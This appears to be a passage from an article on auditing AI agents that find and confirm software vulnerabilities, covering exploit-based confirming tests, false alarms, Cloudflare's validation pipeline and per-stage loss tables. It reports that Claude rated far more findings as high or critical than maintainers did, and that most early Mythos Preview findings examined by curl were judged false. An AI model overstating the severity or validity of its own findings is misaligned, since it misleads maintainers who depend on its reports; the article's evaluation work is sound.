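Requiring a less demanding proof loses far fewer real flaws. ExploitBench, another test in the same evaluations, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. All the models could reach or trigger the flaws, but Mythos Preview gained full control of the program in only 21 cases, and the other models that Anthropic ran never did. An auditor could send an alarm to a reviewer if it comes with a reproducible crash, and use a full attack only to decide which alarms to review first.

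Results depend on the agent's set-up as well as the model. Oke and colleagues used agents to confirm known flaws in web applications and succeeded with 10 of 25, even though the agents knew the type of flaw and the affected component. In the re-evaluation of EVMbench, none of 110 attempts to exploit recent smart contract flaws made a profit. An auditor using that set-up as a confirming test would have rejected every real finding.

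A confirming test also can't recover flaws that the first stage never flagged. *Verify Before You Fix* (2026) tries to find them by running a separate short test on the unflagged code, with one or two generic inputs and a 15-second limit. For the 9,492 contracts that Scanner A passes, this would take up to 40 hours of computer time to look for two remaining flaws. If the short test wrongly confirmed one safe contract in 1,000, it would add about nine false alarms.

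### Working attacks that do not matter

Some confirmed findings are not vulnerabilities because the software is supposed to do what the test detected. Dolan-Gavitt mentions programs for home storage devices that deliberately let their users read any file on the machine. An agent that retrieves a planted secret through one of these programs has proved that it can read the file, but the program's developers intended to allow that. Developers rejected two of Zhao and colleagues' bug reports for the same reason but improved their documentation in response.

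A flaw can also be real but harmless. Zhang and colleagues describe a contract with a reentrancy flaw. Newer versions of the programming language stop any calculation that would make a customer's balance negative. An attacker can still trigger the flaw but can't withdraw more than the balance, so V2E rejects it.

A profit check can confirm a false alarm, because the simulation can make an attack look profitable when it isn't. V2E valued every token at one unit of the blockchain's own currency, so it sometimes counted nearly worthless tokens as a large gain. In three other cases, it bypassed a permission check by letting the attacker deploy the contract, which gave the attacker powers a real outsider would not have.

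Cloudflare has a separate stage in which an agent checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the company's live systems. Of 13,841 findings that had passed earlier checks or come from another tool, 5,442 were duplicates and 1,154 were low-risk or belonged to a different project. The remaining 7,245 went to engineering teams. Counting all 13,841 as confirmed vulnerabilities would have made the workload look nearly twice as large as it was.

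Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its 94.2% figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not plan to fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated the severity of 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same findings that highly.

Garrity also doubted the precision figure because Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings from its ledger, more than the 202 it listed as fixed. That comparison is weaker evidence, since Anthropic also withdraws and replaces an entry when someone edits its details. The maintainers' verdicts are more informative. When curl's maintainers examined five early findings by Mythos Preview, they judged three to be false, one an ordinary bug and one a vulnerability.

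### Measure the losses at each stage

A single precision figure doesn't show where the system loses real flaws. Developers should report how many alarms and known flaws remain after each stage, as in this example, which assumes that Scanner A and the confirming test make independent errors.

| Stage | Units or alarms left | Real flaws left | Real flaws lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts screened | 10,000 | 10 | |
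| Scanner A | 508 | 8 | 2 |
| Confirming test | 12 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Human review | about 7 | 6.7 | 0.5 |

Cloudflare publishes part of such a record. Its discovery system had produced 20,799 candidates, and about 12,057 of them passed validation. But the company does not claim to know how many real flaws the system misses, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in its code. The system must be missing some, since repeated scans keep finding new ones.

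An auditor can estimate how many real flaws the confirming test rejects by having people review a random sample of the rejected alarms. In the example, the test rejects about 495 alarms, and on average fewer than one of them is real. If reviewers check 100 and find no flaws, as many as 13 could still be among the rest, which would mean the test passed only 7 of 20 real flaws. The auditor can combine samples from several batches. After ten batches, the reviewers would probably have found one or two of the eight real flaws among the rejected alarms.

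Running the confirming test on known flaws gives a faster estimate of its sensitivity. If it confirms 90 of 100 known flaws that the scanner had flagged, the 95% interval is about 82% to 95%. Known flaws may be easier to demonstrate than new ones, so the auditor should still sample the rejected alarms.

The record should also include the reason the confirming test rejected each alarm. A safeguard that clearly blocks the attack is good evidence that the alarm was false, but a missing component or a timeout is not. Cloudflare found that temporary errors from a model's provider sometimes arrived as ordinary text, so a failed run looked like a clean one. Reviewers should sample inconclusive rejections more heavily than those with a clear reason, and the auditor should rerun any test that never properly started.
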